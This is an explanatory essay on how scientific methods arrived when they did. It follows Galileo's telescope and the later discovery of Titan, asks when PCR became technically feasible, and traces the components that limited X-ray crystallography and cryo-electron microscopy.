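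The telescope was hard to use, so the people who saw nothing were not necessarily stubborn. In April 1610 Galileo took his telescope to Bologna, where Magini had gathered guests to try it. Galileo recorded two of Jupiter's moons on the first night and all four on the second, but the guests could not find them, and Magini's assistant published a scornful tract. The telescope showed a patch of sky about half as wide as the Moon, and the view shifted whenever the observer's eye moved, so a few minutes was not long enough to learn to use it.

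Skeptics also reasonably objected that the lenses might be creating what people saw, a worry that Ptak (2011) places at the centre of the dispute. People could check a telescope's view of a church tower by walking to the tower, but they had no such check for Jupiter. Clavius, the senior mathematician at the Jesuits' college in Rome, reportedly said in the autumn of 1610 that if Galileo saw four new planets in his telescope, he must have put them there first.

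Other people settled the matter by seeing the same things through other telescopes. The Jesuits built their own, at first with little success, and by December 1610 Clavius had seen the moons of Jupiter. By January his colleagues had confirmed the phases of Venus with a telescope that magnified thirty times. In the spring of 1611 four Jesuit mathematicians reported to Cardinal Robert Bellarmine that the discoveries were real. The Vatican Observatory points out that Galileo copied Jesuit observations of Jupiter's moons in a drawing that a modern book presents as a record of his own.

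That report came more than a year after the first sighting of the moons, and not all of that time went into checking. *I Am Now the Starry Messenger*, a study of the Roman Jesuits' response, suggests that they were inclined to accept the discoveries earlier but that the order's strict rules on unity held them back.

### Why the discoveries stopped

After the summer of 1611, astronomers found almost nothing new with Galileo's type of telescope. Simon Marius's observation of the Andromeda nebula in 1612 was a minor exception.

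One reason was a shortage of light. The light an opening lets in is proportional to its area, and so to the square of its width. Suppose the mask left an opening 1.5 centimetres wide, and the observer's pupil in the dark was 0.75 centimetres wide. The telescope then collected (1.5 / 0.75)² = 4 times as much light as the naked eye. That was enough to show the moons of Jupiter, which would be just visible without a telescope if the planet were not so bright, but not enough to show much fainter objects.

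Astronomers measure faintness in magnitudes, with higher numbers for fainter objects. The naked eye can see stars down to about magnitude 6. Gathering four times as much light extends that by about 1.5 magnitudes, so Galileo could see down to about 7.5. Saturn's largest moon, Titan, is a little fainter than magnitude 8.

So Galileo narrowly missed Titan, and Van Helden thinks he might just have found it in 1612 if he had searched. One of his surviving telescopes has an opening of 2.6 centimetres, which by the same calculation gathers twelve times as much light as the eye. That was enough in principle to show Titan, but the telescope magnified only fourteen times. The surviving telescope that magnifies 21 times has an objective 3.7 centimetres wide, of which the mask leaves 1.6 centimetres open. Removing the mask would have let in five times as much light, but it would also have brought back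 the blur.

The other reason was the concave eyepiece. The University of Oxford's *Galileo's first telescopes, 1609-10* explains that with this design the field of view narrows rapidly as the magnification rises. At twentyfold it was already hard to find a planet. A better objective alone would not have solved this problem.

### A different eyepiece

Kepler proposed the solution in his *Dioptrice* of 1611. He replaced the concave eyepiece with a convex one, placed beyond the point where the objective forms its image. The image is upside down, but the field is much wider, so the telescope can magnify more.

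Hardly anyone took up the design at once. Two convex lenses show nothing obvious unless they are the right distance apart, an upside-down view is a nuisance on land, and Galileo complained that the book was too hard to understand. The Jesuit astronomer Christoph Scheiner used the design to project images of the Sun from about 1615. In the 1630s Francesco Fontana of Naples was making telescopes of this type that magnified about twice as much as Galileo's.

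The lenses also had to improve again. A convex eyepiece made the coloured fringes around bright objects worse, which forced makers to use weaker curves and longer tubes. Around 1645, the monk Antonius Maria Schyrlaeus de Rheita and the optician Johannes Wiesel found better ways of polishing, which let makers widen the opening in the mask. So although the design dates from 1611, astronomers probably could not have found Titan with it until closer to 1645.

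Christiaan Huygens found Saturn's moon Titan in 1655, using a telescope about 12 feet long that magnified 50 times. Johannes Hevelius in Danzig had already seen it and taken it for a star. Huygens was lucky that Saturn's rings were nearly edge-on to the Earth that year. Titan therefore seemed to move back and forth along a straight line through the planet, which made it much easier to recognise as a moon. By early 1656 he had also worked out that the changing "companions" seen beside Saturn were a thin, flat ring.

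By 1665 Giuseppe Campani in Rome was making objective lenses with a clear opening of 10 centimetres, which collect nearly 180 times as much light as a dark-adapted eye. With Campani's telescopes, Giovanni Domenico Cassini discovered four more moons of Saturn between 1671 and 1684. Huygens, who kept grinding his own lenses, never managed to see the last two.

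## Were the parts ready before the idea? The polymerase chain reaction

Telescope lenses looked ready long before they were. The parts for PCR were ready only a few years before somebody thought to combine them, but the method is known as something any biochemist could have put together much earlier from things already in the freezer. Its inventor encouraged this view in *The Polymerase Chain Reaction* (Mullis, 1993), recalling that there was "not a single unknown in the scheme" and that other people had already done every step. If the parts had been ready that long, a patient search through known techniques could have found PCR much sooner.

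### How the copying works

A DNA molecule has two strands, each a chain of four kinds of unit called bases. Each kind of base pairs with only one other kind, so either strand is enough to rebuild its partner. Cells do this with an enzyme, DNA polymerase, which moves along a single strand and adds the matching bases. The enzyme can only lengthen a primer, a short piece of DNA, typically about 20 bases long, that has already stuck to the strand.

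For PCR, a chemist designs two primers, one for each end of the chosen stretch, and adds a huge excess of both to the sample. Each cycle then has three steps:

1. Heating the tube to about 95°C separates the two strands.
2. When the tube cools, one primer sticks to each strand, at opposite ends of the stretch. There are so many primers that they usually get there before the two strands can rejoin.
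3. The polymerase lengthens each primer across the stretch, so that one double-stranded copy becomes two.

The chemist then heats the tube again. The copies from one cycle are copied in the next, so the number of copies can double every time.

Mullis, Faloona and colleagues (1986), in *Specific Enzymatic Amplification of DNA In Vitro*, explain why the product also has a definite length. The first copies begin at a primer but run past the far end of the stretch. When the polymerase copies one of these overlong strands, it has to stop at the first primer, where that strand began. Pieces that run exactly from one primer to the other then multiply exponentially, while the overlong ones increase only by a fixed number per cycle. PCR therefore selects a stretch from a mixture as well as copying it.

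Suppose the tube starts with *N*₀ copies of the stretch, and each cycle successfully copies a fraction *E* of those present. After *n* cycles the number of copies is

N = N₀(1 + E)ⁿ

With perfect copying (*E* = 1), 30 cycles turn one molecule into 2³⁰, or about a billion. If only 80 percent of the molecules are copied in each cycle (*E* = 0.8), 30 cycles produce 1.8³⁰, or about 45 million, which is about 96 percent fewer.

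### Dating the ingredients

A dated list of ingredients gives the earliest feasible date for PCR, which is the latest one in the right-hand column.

| What PCR needs | First available | Good enough for PCR in an ordinary laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| DNA polymerase | 1956–57 | By 1971 |
| A way to detect the product | 1973 | 1975 |
| Known sequences from which to design primers | A few short ones by the early 1970s | 1977–80 |
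| Synthetic primers | Handmade in a few laboratories by the early 1970s | About 1981 |
| A heat-stable polymerase (very helpful, but not essential) | 1976 | 1976 |

Genetics Unzipped's *The Story of PCR* gives the history of the enzymes. Arthur and Sylvy Kornberg found a DNA polymerase in the bacterium *E. coli* in 1956 and had isolated it by 1957. In 1969 Thomas Brock discovered *Thermus aquaticus*, a bacterium that lives in Yellowstone's hot springs. Alice Chien and John Trela purified its polymerase, now called Taq, in 1976 and showed that it survived temperatures above 90°C.

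Biologists could detect a specific DNA sequence with the Southern blot, which transfers DNA from a gel to a membrane. A radioactive probe then sticks to the matching sequence and shows where it is. Fore, Wiechers and Cook-Deegan (2006), in *The effects of business practices, licensing, and intellectual property*, date the method to 1973, two years before Edwin Southern published it.

To design primers, biologists had to know the sequence at each end of the stretch of DNA they wanted to copy, and sequences were scarce until Frederick Sanger published a fast way to read DNA in 1977. By 1980 biologists had the full sequences of the widely used plasmid pBR322 (a plasmid is a small ring of bacterial DNA) and of the human beta-globin gene, where the sickle-cell mutation lies. Both became early targets for PCR.

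Primers were the last essential item to become good enough. Hamilton Smith, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on enzymes that cut DNA, told the U.S. District Court (1991) in San Francisco how biologists used to get them. Before about 1980, they usually grew bacteria containing a suitable plasmid, broke them open, cut the plasmid with enzymes, separated the pieces on a gel and extracted the one they wanted. If no plasmid contained the right sequence, they had to persuade one of the few chemists who could synthesize DNA to make the primer. In the early 1980s they could buy primers, and by 1984 a machine could make them automatically.

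The earliest feasible date is therefore about 1981, when Mullis's laboratory automated the work. That estimate could be off by two or three years either way. A demonstration takes only two primers, and a determined biologist with the right contacts might have had them made in 1978, but cheap primers for everyday use were not common until 1982 or 1983. One laboratory, however, had a known sequence and could make its own primers almost a decade before most others.

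### The proposal of 1971

Har Gobind Khorana's group was building the first synthetic gene, which encoded a transfer RNA, one of the molecules that cells use to make proteins. The chemists had to assemble the gene from short pieces of handmade DNA. They expected to get only a few micrograms, and wanted to use an enzyme to make more.

In a 1971 paper, Kjell Kleppe and others in the group proposed heating the gene to separate its strands and then cooling it with "a sufficiently large excess of the two appropriate primers". A polymerase would complete both strands, giving two copies of the gene. The chemists could repeat the cycle, though they would have to add fresh enzyme each time because the heat destroyed it.

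Evidence from the 1991 trial contradicts Genetics Unzipped's suggestion that nobody in the laboratory got round to testing this, perhaps because adding the enzyme was such a chore. The chemical company DuPont was trying to overturn the PCR patents of Cetus, the Californian biotechnology company where Mullis had worked, by arguing that Khorana's group had described the method first. Smith, a witness for Cetus, reviewed the group's later writings for the U.S. District Court. In a 1974 paper, Khorana and a colleague reported a "severe limitation" on how much DNA the two-primer approach could make. They had turned to a different method, attaching one strand to cellulose particles and copying it separately. According to a 1975 progress report, the group had managed two or three rounds of copying, but not extensive and complete copying of the gene. Even three perfect rounds would have multiplied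 the DNA only eightfold.

Smith suggested two reasons for the failure. The group wanted to manufacture DNA, so it would have started with a lot of it, perhaps a microgram per tube. At that concentration the strands tend to rejoin each other before the primers can bind, which is why PCR usually starts with a hundred to a million times less. The gene was also a poor choice, because its single strands fold into a cloverleaf shape. The polymerase can stop at a fold, leaving a copy with no place for the second primer, or skip across it and leave out the middle of the gene. These are guesses, since the 1974 paper didn't describe the primers or the product in any detail, and Smith was helping Cetus defend its patents. But Khorana's group had admitted the failure in writing years before those patents existed.

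By 1979 the group no longer needed the method, because it had finished its 207-base-pair gene and put it into bacteria, which copied the gene whenever they divided.

Under cross-examination, Smith conceded that if the steps in Khorana's 1972 grant application had worked, two cycles would have produced four complete copies. So the two-primer cycle was not new in 1983. But Khorana's group wanted more of the DNA it already had in pure form, and never proposed starting with a trace of DNA in a mixture and multiplying it a millionfold. When the US patent office re-examined Cetus's patents in 1990, it noted that the earlier papers did not mention exponential copying. In February 1991, the jury upheld the patents.

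### Mullis's idea and the work at Cetus

Mullis ran the laboratory that made primers for the rest of Cetus, and its machine made them faster than the company's biologists could use them. One night in the spring of 1983, he was driving to his cabin and planning a way to read a single base in human DNA. He added a second primer to the plan, partly to check the result and partly to use up the surplus. Then he worried about stray DNA building blocks in the sample. He realised that letting the polymerase use them up first would double the amount of target DNA, and that he could deliberately repeat the step. He stopped the car and worked out that thirty doublings would give about a billion copies.

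Back at work, Mullis searched the library and found no record of anyone trying the idea, although Kleppe's paper had been in print for twelve years. Genetics Unzipped calls it plausible that Mullis had read the paper, but offers no evidence. Smith testified that he had not heard of the paper in 1984 and had never spoken to anyone who had. Most of Mullis's colleagues were not excited when he described the idea.

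In his first experiment, in September 1983, he tried to avoid the tedious cycles of heating and cooling. He boiled human DNA with the primers once, added polymerase and left the tube at 37°C overnight, hoping that the strands would keep coming apart by themselves. The next day he found no product. Heating and cooling repeatedly didn't work on human DNA either, so he switched to a short stretch of pBR322, and on 16 December he saw a faint band of the right size.

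Getting the reaction to work on human DNA took most of another year and a larger team, which Cetus set up in the summer of 1984. Spahich's *A Not-So-Simple Idea* tells the story from the perspective of Henry Erlich, who led the company's human genetics group. The team was trying to copy 110 base pairs of the beta-globin gene, but its gels showed only a smear. Late in 1984 Erlich and Randy Saiki tested the smear with a Southern blot and found a clear band at 110 base pairs.

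Most of the smear was DNA other than the beta-globin target. When Mullis and colleagues cloned the product of a similar reaction, more than 80 percent of the clones contained the primer sequences, but only about 1 percent contained beta-globin. Even so, the reaction had enriched the target about 270,000 times, because a stretch of 110 base pairs makes up only about one part in 27 million of a human genome of 3 billion base pairs.

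The polymerase caused most of the problems. Cetus was using the Klenow fragment, a shortened form of the *E. coli* enzyme, which works best at about 37°C. At that temperature primers also stick to sequences that match them only partly, and the polymerase copies those as well. The heating step destroyed the enzyme, so somebody had to open the tube and add more in every cycle. Each cycle took at least six minutes, so a run of 25 cycles kept a person at the bench for at least two and a half hours.

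Taq polymerase solved both problems. It survives the heating, and it copies DNA at about 70°C, where primers bind much more selectively. David Gelfand and Susanne Stoffel at Cetus purified it in three weeks of overtime. With Taq, the gel showed a distinct beta-globin band without a probe. The tube could also stay closed, so a machine could do the heating and cooling. Cetus and its partner Perkin-Elmer were selling such machines by November 1987.

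### Why it didn't happen earlier

Cloning may have reduced the need for PCR, but some biologists still wanted a better method. From 1973 they could copy a piece of DNA by inserting it into bacteria, which was enough for Khorana's group. This was much less convenient for comparing human genes, because it meant cloning a whole library of fragments, searching it for the right one, and doing the same for the next variant. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* calls the isolation and amplification of a specific gene an outstanding problem until PCR. Prize speeches naturally favor the winner's work, but Erlich's group was already looking for better ways to detect single-base mutations before 1983. Mullis had proposed one, but it failed when the target was as rare as a single gene in human DNA.

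The shortage of primers and known sequences explains more of the delay. In a recollection reprinted on the web page *Dr. Joshua Lederberg (born 1925)*, Mullis describes reminding Lederberg, a geneticist who was looking at his poster, that in earlier years primers had not been readily available and hardly any sequences were known.

For most of the time between 1971 and 1981, then, an ordinary laboratory could not have used PCR even if somebody there had thought of it. The idea was practical but overlooked for only about two years before Mullis had it. Without him, it might have been overlooked for longer. By the time Cetus published in December 1985, many laboratories had been able to make primers easily for at least a year, but no independent inventor came forward. DuPont had every reason to look for one, but it relied on Khorana's work instead.

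Cetus's lawyer told the jury that the silence between 1975 and 1985 was "among the most compelling evidence in the case", as Bernstein reported for the trade publication BioWorld. This is a good argument for the second half of that decade, but the lack of primers explains the silence in the first half just as well.

### What PCR opened up

Results followed quickly once the method worked. The first published use, in December 1985, was a test for the sickle-cell mutation, and by 1991 more than a thousand papers a year were citing the original PCR publications. Fore and colleagues and the Simons Foundation's *Exponentially Important* describe uses in many fields:

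- In medicine, doctors could test for inherited diseases and match organ donors with recipients. Researchers were detecting HIV in cell lines by 1987.
- Forensic scientists could identify a person from a single hair. Erlich used PCR in a criminal case and, a year later, to help clear someone who had already been convicted.
- Researchers studying ancient DNA could work with traces from extinct animals. They had already cloned some DNA from the quagga, an extinct kind of zebra, in 1984, so this field was not waiting entirely on PCR.
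- The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, used PCR throughout, alongside cloning.

PCR also led to new methods. Multiplex PCR (1988) copies several stretches of DNA in one tube. Reverse transcription PCR first converts RNA into DNA, so it can detect RNA viruses such as the one that causes COVID-19. Real-time PCR measures how much DNA was in the sample by tracking a fluorescent dye as the copies build up. This method began with a mistake at Cetus in the early 1990s, when Bob Griffith added the dye at the start of a reaction instead of the end. Digital PCR divides the sample into many thousands of droplets and counts those that contain the target.

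### What a search could have saved

A persistent search through combinations of known techniques could not have brought PCR into general use much before 1981, because hardly anyone could get primers before then. It might have found the idea in 1981 instead of 1983. Kleppe's scheme was in print, but so was the report that it had failed, and a person or AI that accepted the failure as conclusive would have rejected the scheme. Pursuing it would have taken more judgement than combining parts. The searcher would have had to suspect that the trouble came from copying large amounts of one awkward gene, and that a trace of some other DNA might work better.

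Taq polymerase would have been much easier to find. Klenow, the enzyme first used in PCR, had to be replaced after every heating, so anyone using it would want an enzyme that survives the heat, and a 1976 paper had already described one. Cetus first saw PCR work in December 1983, but the paper from the May 1986 meeting where Mullis presented it still used Klenow. A literature search at the start of 1984 could have saved about two years, even allowing a few months to purify the enzyme.

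Finding both the idea and the enzyme promptly would therefore have saved about four of the 17 years between Kleppe's proposal and 1988, when Cetus published the version with Taq. Cetus spent much of its remaining time testing different temperatures and concentrations at the bench and convincing its managers that PCR was worth funding.

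## Which component holds a method back? X-ray crystallography and cryo-electron microscopy

Anyone who ran PCR by hand in 1985 knew the enzyme needed replacing, because they had to add fresh enzyme in every cycle. The limiting component of an instrument is usually harder to identify. Its builders see a blurred image that several parts could be causing, and they may spend years improving the wrong one.

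For decades, the two main methods for locating the atoms in a protein performed far below their potential. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which determines much of what the protein does. Neighbouring atoms in the chain are only 1 to 1.5 ångströms (Å) apart, and an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre. A map with a resolution of 6 Å shows roughly where the chain runs. Researchers can reliably work out where the atoms are at about 3 Å, which crystallographers have long treated as the threshold, according to the review *Structural Biology*.

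### How a crystal scatters X-rays

X-rays have a short enough wavelength to show atoms, but nobody had a lens that could focus them into a picture of a molecule. In 1912 Max von Laue and his colleagues in Munich found that a crystal scatters a beam of X-rays into a pattern of separate spots. This scattering is X-ray diffraction. Later that year William Lawrence Bragg, a student at Cambridge, explained the spots by treating the crystal as a stack of flat layers of atoms. Each layer reflects a little of the beam. A wave that reflects from a deeper layer travels further, and the reflections reinforce one another only if the extra distance is a whole number of wavelengths:

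nλ = 2d sin θ

Here *λ* is the wavelength, *d* is the distance between layers, *θ* is the angle between the beam and the layers, and *n* is a whole number. X-rays from a copper target have a wavelength of 1.54 Å, and common salt has layers 2.82 Å apart. For *n* = 1, sin *θ* = 1.54 / (2 × 2.82) = 0.273, so the crystal reflects strongly at about 15.8°. Crystallographers measure the angle and use the formula to find the distance.

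The positions of the spots depend on how often the crystal's pattern repeats, and their brightness depends on how the atoms are arranged within each repeat. Bragg and his father solved the structure of salt in 1913, within about a year of the discovery. Salt has only two kinds of atom in a very regular arrangement, so they could guess the structure, calculate how bright each spot should be and compare that with the brightness they measured.

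The first obstacle with proteins was the sample. Protein crystals are full of water and lose their order as they dry, so they gave hardly any diffraction pattern until 1934, when J. D. Bernal and Dorothy Hodgkin kept a crystal wet. In 1937 Max Perutz, who worked in Bernal's laboratory in Cambridge, began to study haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. He soon had excellent X-ray photographs but could not interpret them, and Pietzsch's *Cracking the phase problem* recounts that he changed the subject when people asked what they meant.

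### The missing half of the information

*X-ray analysis of haemoglobin* (Perutz, 1962) describes how to turn the spots back into a picture. Each pair of matching spots corresponds to a wave of electron density running through the crystal, and adding up all the waves gives an image of the molecule. A crystallographer needs each wave's strength and its phase (where its crests fall) to add them, but the film records only the strength. With the wrong phases, the same spots could produce any number of different images. This phase problem also arises in imaging without crystals, where algorithms can now often solve it.

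Guessing the structure, which had worked for salt, was hopeless for a molecule of 10,000 atoms. Perutz tried to avoid the problem with a Patterson map, which needs no phases but shows only the distances between atoms. He measured thousands of spots by eye to make one. In 1951 his research student Francis Crick told a group of protein crystallographers that this could not work. Crick said one method might work, which was to add a heavy atom to each molecule without disturbing the crystal and see how the spots changed. J. M. Robertson had used this method on small molecules.

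A rough calculation shows why one mercury atom can make a visible difference among thousands of other atoms, though this had seemed unlikely. Haemoglobin has about 5,000 atoms other than hydrogen, with around 7 electrons each. If all their waves were in step, the total strength would be 35,000, counting one unit per electron. In most directions the timings are close to random, so the waves largely cancel, and a typical total is about √5,000 × 7, or 500. A mercury atom's 80 electrons sit close together and scatter nearly in step, so one such atom can change the strength of a typical wave by up to 80/500, or 16 percent.

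The change also reveals the phase. Crystallographers can find the mercury atom's position from the differences between the two patterns, and then calculate both the strength and the phase of its wave. Suppose that wave has a strength of 80 and the protein's has a strength of 500. A combined strength of 580 means that their crests coincide, and 420 means that the crests of one fall on the troughs of the other. A combined strength of 506 means that the waves are a quarter of a cycle apart, but it doesn't show which one is ahead. Crystallographers can work that out by using a second compound that puts a heavy atom somewhere else.

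In 1953 Perutz received a paper by Austin Riggs of Harvard showing that haemoglobin still carried oxygen normally after taking up mercury, so its structure had probably not changed. Perutz soaked his crystals in a mercury solution and saw the differences he needed. He expected to have the structure within a year, but it took six.

### From phases to computers to crystals

Researchers spent those six years on problems that had not mattered while the phases were unknown. John Kendrew, Perutz's colleague, was working on myoglobin, a smaller relative of haemoglobin that stores oxygen in muscle. In *Myoglobin and the structure of proteins*, Kendrew (1962) recalls testing several hundred heavy-atom compounds to find two or three that attached in the right way. No theory could predict which compounds would work.

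The next difficulty was arithmetic. Doubling the resolution in three dimensions takes eight times as many spots. Kendrew's 6 Å map of 1957 used 400 spots, and his 2 Å map of 1959 used nearly 10,000. When the three-dimensional work began in 1955, no computer was fast enough to handle the full set of 25,000 spots. Perutz reports that the final calculation for the 2 Å map took about 5 billion additions and subtractions. A person doing one a second would need almost 160 years. EDSAC II, a computer built in Cambridge, took about 12 hours.

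By then, measuring the spots had become the slowest part. To get reliable phases at 2 Å, Kendrew's group measured about 250,000 spots on film, from several compounds and exposures. An automatic instrument that counted X-rays and punched the results onto tape arrived just in time for the 1.4 Å map. The pattern faded out at that resolution because the molecules in the crystal were not lined up any more exactly, so a better detector or computer could not have improved the resolution further.

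In about 25 years, the component limiting protein crystallography changed from wet crystals to phases, then to heavy-atom compounds, computers and the measurement of spots. Perutz thought his group was lucky that computers had always just kept up with its needs. In 1962 Kendrew predicted that a reliable way to attach heavy atoms to proteins would do more than anything else to open up the field. Crystallographers later found other ways to get phases, such as tuning the X-ray wavelength or starting from the known structure of a similar protein.

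The method led to a long series of discoveries, including these:

- Hodgkin worked out the structures of penicillin in 1945 and vitamin B12 in the mid-1950s.
- James Watson and Crick found the double helix of DNA in 1953, using X-ray photographs by Rosalind Franklin and Maurice Wilkins's group at King's College London.
- Perutz found that two of haemoglobin's four chains move more than 7 Å further apart when it gives up its oxygen.
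- In the late 1960s, crystallographers explained how the digestive enzyme chymotrypsin cuts other proteins.

Watson and Crick worked out the structure of DNA without solving the phase problem. X-ray photographs gave them the helix's main dimensions, and they built models from known chemical parts until one fitted. This worked because DNA has the same simple shape along its whole length. It would not have worked for myoglobin, which turned out to have no symmetry and a shape nobody could have guessed.

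The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of such structures, released 13 from X-ray crystallography in 1976 and 10,084 in 2025, according to RCSB PDB's *Growth of Structures from X-ray Crystallography Experiments Released per Year*. But the method still needs a crystal, and many proteins, especially those in cell membranes, are very hard to crystallize. For these proteins the crystal became the limiting component, and a method that didn't need crystals would remove that limit.

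### Why electrons need ice and averaging

Electron microscopes have lenses, so their images contain the phases. The electrons' wavelength is about 0.02 Å, much shorter than the distance between atoms. Yet for decades these microscopes showed proteins only as blobs.

The electrons used in cryo-electron microscopy destroy the sample. For every electron that scatters usefully, three or four others leave energy in the sample and break chemical bonds, as Bai, Fernandez and colleagues (2013) explain in *Ribosome structures to near-atomic resolution from thirty thousand cryo-EM particles*. X-rays do far more damage for the same amount of information, but a crystal spreads the damage over an enormous number of molecules, while a molecule imaged on its own takes all of it. The microscopist must therefore use very few electrons, which makes the image grainy.

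*Reaching the Information Limit in Cryo-EM of Biological Macromolecules* (Glaeser and Hall, 2011) gives figures for how grainy the images are. Fine detail survives a dose of at most about 20 electrons per square ångström. At that dose, a patch 3 Å by 3 Å receives about 180 electrons, and the count varies randomly by √180, or about 13, which is 7 percent. With perfect optics, a piece of protein 3 Å thick changes the count by less than 1 percent compared with the ice around it, so the noise is about nine times as large as the signal.

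From 1975 onwards, Joachim Frank dealt with the noise by averaging the images of many copies of the same molecule. Averaging *N* images reduces the noise by a factor of √*N*, so about 80 images bring it down to the level of the signal, and a clear picture takes many more. The copies lie at different angles, so a computer has to work out the angle of each one, group similar views and combine them into a three-dimensional map. If the images are too noisy, the computer gets the angles wrong, which blurs the map further.

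Water was another obstacle, because it evaporates in the microscope's vacuum. Biologists used to dry their samples in a heavy-metal stain, but this shows only the outline of a molecule and rarely gives a resolution better than 15 to 20 Å. In the early 1980s Jacques Dubochet's group in Heidelberg kept the water by freezing it. They blotted a drop of solution to a very thin film and plunged it into liquid ethane cooled by liquid nitrogen. The water froze too quickly to form crystals and became a kind of glass, a process called vitrification. The cold also reduced the effect of the radiation. Biologists still prepare most samples for cryo-electron microscopy, or cryo-EM, in essentially this way.

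### What physics allowed

By the mid-1990s cryo-EM had its main parts, and Richard Henderson, who worked at the same Cambridge laboratory as Perutz and Kendrew, calculated how good it could become. *The potential and limitations of neutrons, electrons and X-rays (1995)* concluded that about 10,000 images should be enough for an atomic structure without any crystal. The molecule had to be large enough for a computer to work out its angle, which meant about 100,000 daltons, or somewhat larger than haemoglobin. (A dalton is roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom.)

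Real microscopes did much worse. The ribosome, the large assembly that makes proteins in cells, is a good test. In 2000 the best map of a bacterial ribosome used 73,000 images and reached only 11.5 Å. Ten years later a map of a wheat ribosome reached 5.5 Å, but it took almost 1.4 million images. That was 140 times as many as Henderson had calculated were necessary, and the map still wasn't detailed enough to place the atoms.

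Glaeser and Hall attributed the gap to three causes just before the new detectors came into use:

- **The detector added noise.** Film was the best available, but it recorded the electrons imperfectly. Digital cameras first turned the electrons into light, which blurred the image.
- **The optics lost contrast.** Protein is almost transparent to electrons, so microscopists put the image slightly out of focus to make it visible. This gives a fifth to a tenth of the contrast that an ideal device, a phase plate, would provide.
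- **The sample moved.** Fine detail faded much faster in images than in diffraction patterns from the same samples. The molecules themselves were therefore still in good order, and something was blurring the pictures.

They did not say which of these would matter most, and expected progress on all three.

### The detectors of 2012 and 2013

The detector came first, after about a decade of work. *From electron crystallography to single particle cryoEM* (Henderson, 2017) describes how Renato Turchetta, an engineer at a laboratory near Oxford, brought a sensor to Cambridge in 2002 that detected electrons directly instead of turning them into light. The signal was excellent, but the beam soon ruined the pixels. Wasi Faruqi and others spent years making the sensors resistant to radiation and thinning them so that electrons would not bounce back into the pixels. In 2009 they showed that such detectors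 could outperform film, and by 2013 three companies were selling them.

Direct detectors were also fast enough to record a video, so a computer could follow each molecule as it moved and line up the frames before adding them together. Bai and colleagues recorded 16 frames in a one-second exposure and found that the ribosomes moved by about 4 Å on average, which is enough to blur out the atoms.

They also separated the effects of the two improvements. With 15,202 pairs of ribosome images from the new detector, they got a resolution of 6.5 Å without correcting for movement and 5.1 Å after correcting for it. Using both improvements, they produced a 4.5 Å map of a yeast ribosome from about 36,000 images. This was better than the wheat map, which used about 40 times as many images.

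Maps of other molecules improved too. Henderson had chosen the enzyme β-galactosidase as a difficult test in 1997. In 2011 his group's best map, made from film, had a resolution of 11 Å. Another group reached 2.2 Å in 2015. The detector accounted for only part of this improvement, because the later work also used better software and higher magnification. Film could also work well in favourable cases. *Tilt-Pair Analysis of Images from a Range of Different Specimens* reports that the best map of a large particle had already reached 3.3 Å by 2011. Most such maps were of viruses with 60 identical units each, so each image provided 60 views of the same unit. The new detectors made maps of the same quality possible for molecules with little or no symmetry.

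The number of new structures each year shows how quickly biologists took up the method. The cryo-EM figures come from RCSB PDB's *Growth of Structures from 3DEM Experiments Released per Year*, which also counts structures from some related kinds of electron microscopy.

| Year | Structures from electron microscopy | Structures from X-ray crystallography |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 43 | 6,197 |
| 2012 | 67 | 8,141 |
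| 2014 | 192 | 8,798 |
| 2016 | 412 | 9,921 |
| 2020 | 2,386 | 11,194 |
| 2024 | 5,789 | 9,196 |
| 2025 | 7,240 | 10,084 |

In *Extending the reach of single-particle cryoEM*, Patwardhan, Henderson and Russo (2025) expected electron microscopy to catch up with crystallography early in 2025. It did not catch up over the year as a whole, though it is still growing much faster. EMDataResource's *Statistics* (2026) lists 36,302 structures from electron microscopy in the archive as of 12 August 2026.

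The early results included the structures of human mitochondrial ribosomes, an enzyme that microbes use to make methane, and the ion channel that responds to heat and to the burning ingredient of chilli peppers. Biologists had tried for years to crystallize many such molecules. In February 2020 a group in Texas published the structure of the new coronavirus's spike protein, about six weeks after the virus's genome became public. That year two teams also located individual atoms in a protein by cryo-EM for the first time (Wang 2022, *A commentary of “Cryo-EM achieves atomic resolution”*).

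### Dividing up the shortfall

The history of cryo-EM suggests a procedure for finding the limiting component of any instrument:

1. Calculate how well the instrument would perform if every component were perfect.
2. Measure how far it falls short, in a unit that matters to its users.
3. Work out how much of the shortfall each component causes, testing it separately if possible.
4. Estimate how much a realistic improvement to each component would change the result.

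Cryo-EM is unusually well suited to this, because its users can express most kinds of blur as a single number. The B-factor, in square ångströms, measures how fast detail fades as it gets finer. Henderson gives a formula in which the number of images needed to reach a resolution of *d* grows mainly as

exp(B / 2d²)

In the decade or so before direct detectors, B was typically between 500 and 1,000. A 1997 map of the hepatitis B virus's core had a B-factor of about 500 and reached 7.4 Å with some 6,400 particles. According to the formula, halving that to 3.7 Å would require nearly 900,000 times as many particles. Collecting more data was not a practical way to reach that resolution, so the images had to improve. By 2017 the best B-factors were about 90.

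B-factors from separate causes add up, so each cause multiplies the number of images needed. Suppose a microscope has a total B of 90, of which movement contributes 60, the optics 20 and the detector 10. At 3 Å, movement multiplies the number of images by exp(60/18), or about 28, the optics by 3 and the detector by 1.7. Perfect optics and a perfect detector together would cut the number of images to about a fifth, while stopping the movement alone would cut it to about 1/28. Movement is therefore the place to start, unless it would be much harder to fix.

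In practice the shares are less certain, and some problems do not show up as blur. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that the physical minimum for a 3 Å map is about 680 copies of a molecule. Detectors still lose over half the information at the finest detail they can record, but Patwardhan and colleagues expect the biggest gains to come from better sample preparation. Many molecules drift to the surface of the water film before it freezes, and contact with the air damages them. Researchers sometimes discard 99.9 percent of the particles they image. Automation has made these losses tolerable by collecting millions of images, which has probably made the problem easier to ignore.

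### When two components limit at once

The procedure can fail when two components limit the result to about the same level. Replacing either one alone then changes very little, so someone who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither matters.

This seems to have happened to Henderson. In 1975 he and Nigel Unwin published a 7 Å map of bacteriorhodopsin, a membrane protein that naturally forms crystals one molecule thick. The method should have been able to show finer detail. They suspected the film and the scanners, so they tried other films and built better scanners, but this helped little. The group then spent several years trying to get the missing phases from diffraction instead of from better images.

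In the mid-1980s, electron microscopes with very cold samples finally gave images with detail finer than 4 Å. But for detail finer than about 6 Å, the phases from different images were no more consistent than random numbers. A slight tilt in the electron beam caused this. The error it produces is inversely proportional to the cube of the detail's size, so it is eight times as large at 3.5 Å as at 7 Å. Two published papers had already explained the effect, including one from 1979 by Henderson's collaborator Fritz Zemlin. When Henderson's group added a correction to its software, the phases agreed at once. The group published a two-dimensional view at 3.5 Å in 1986 and an atomic model in 1990.

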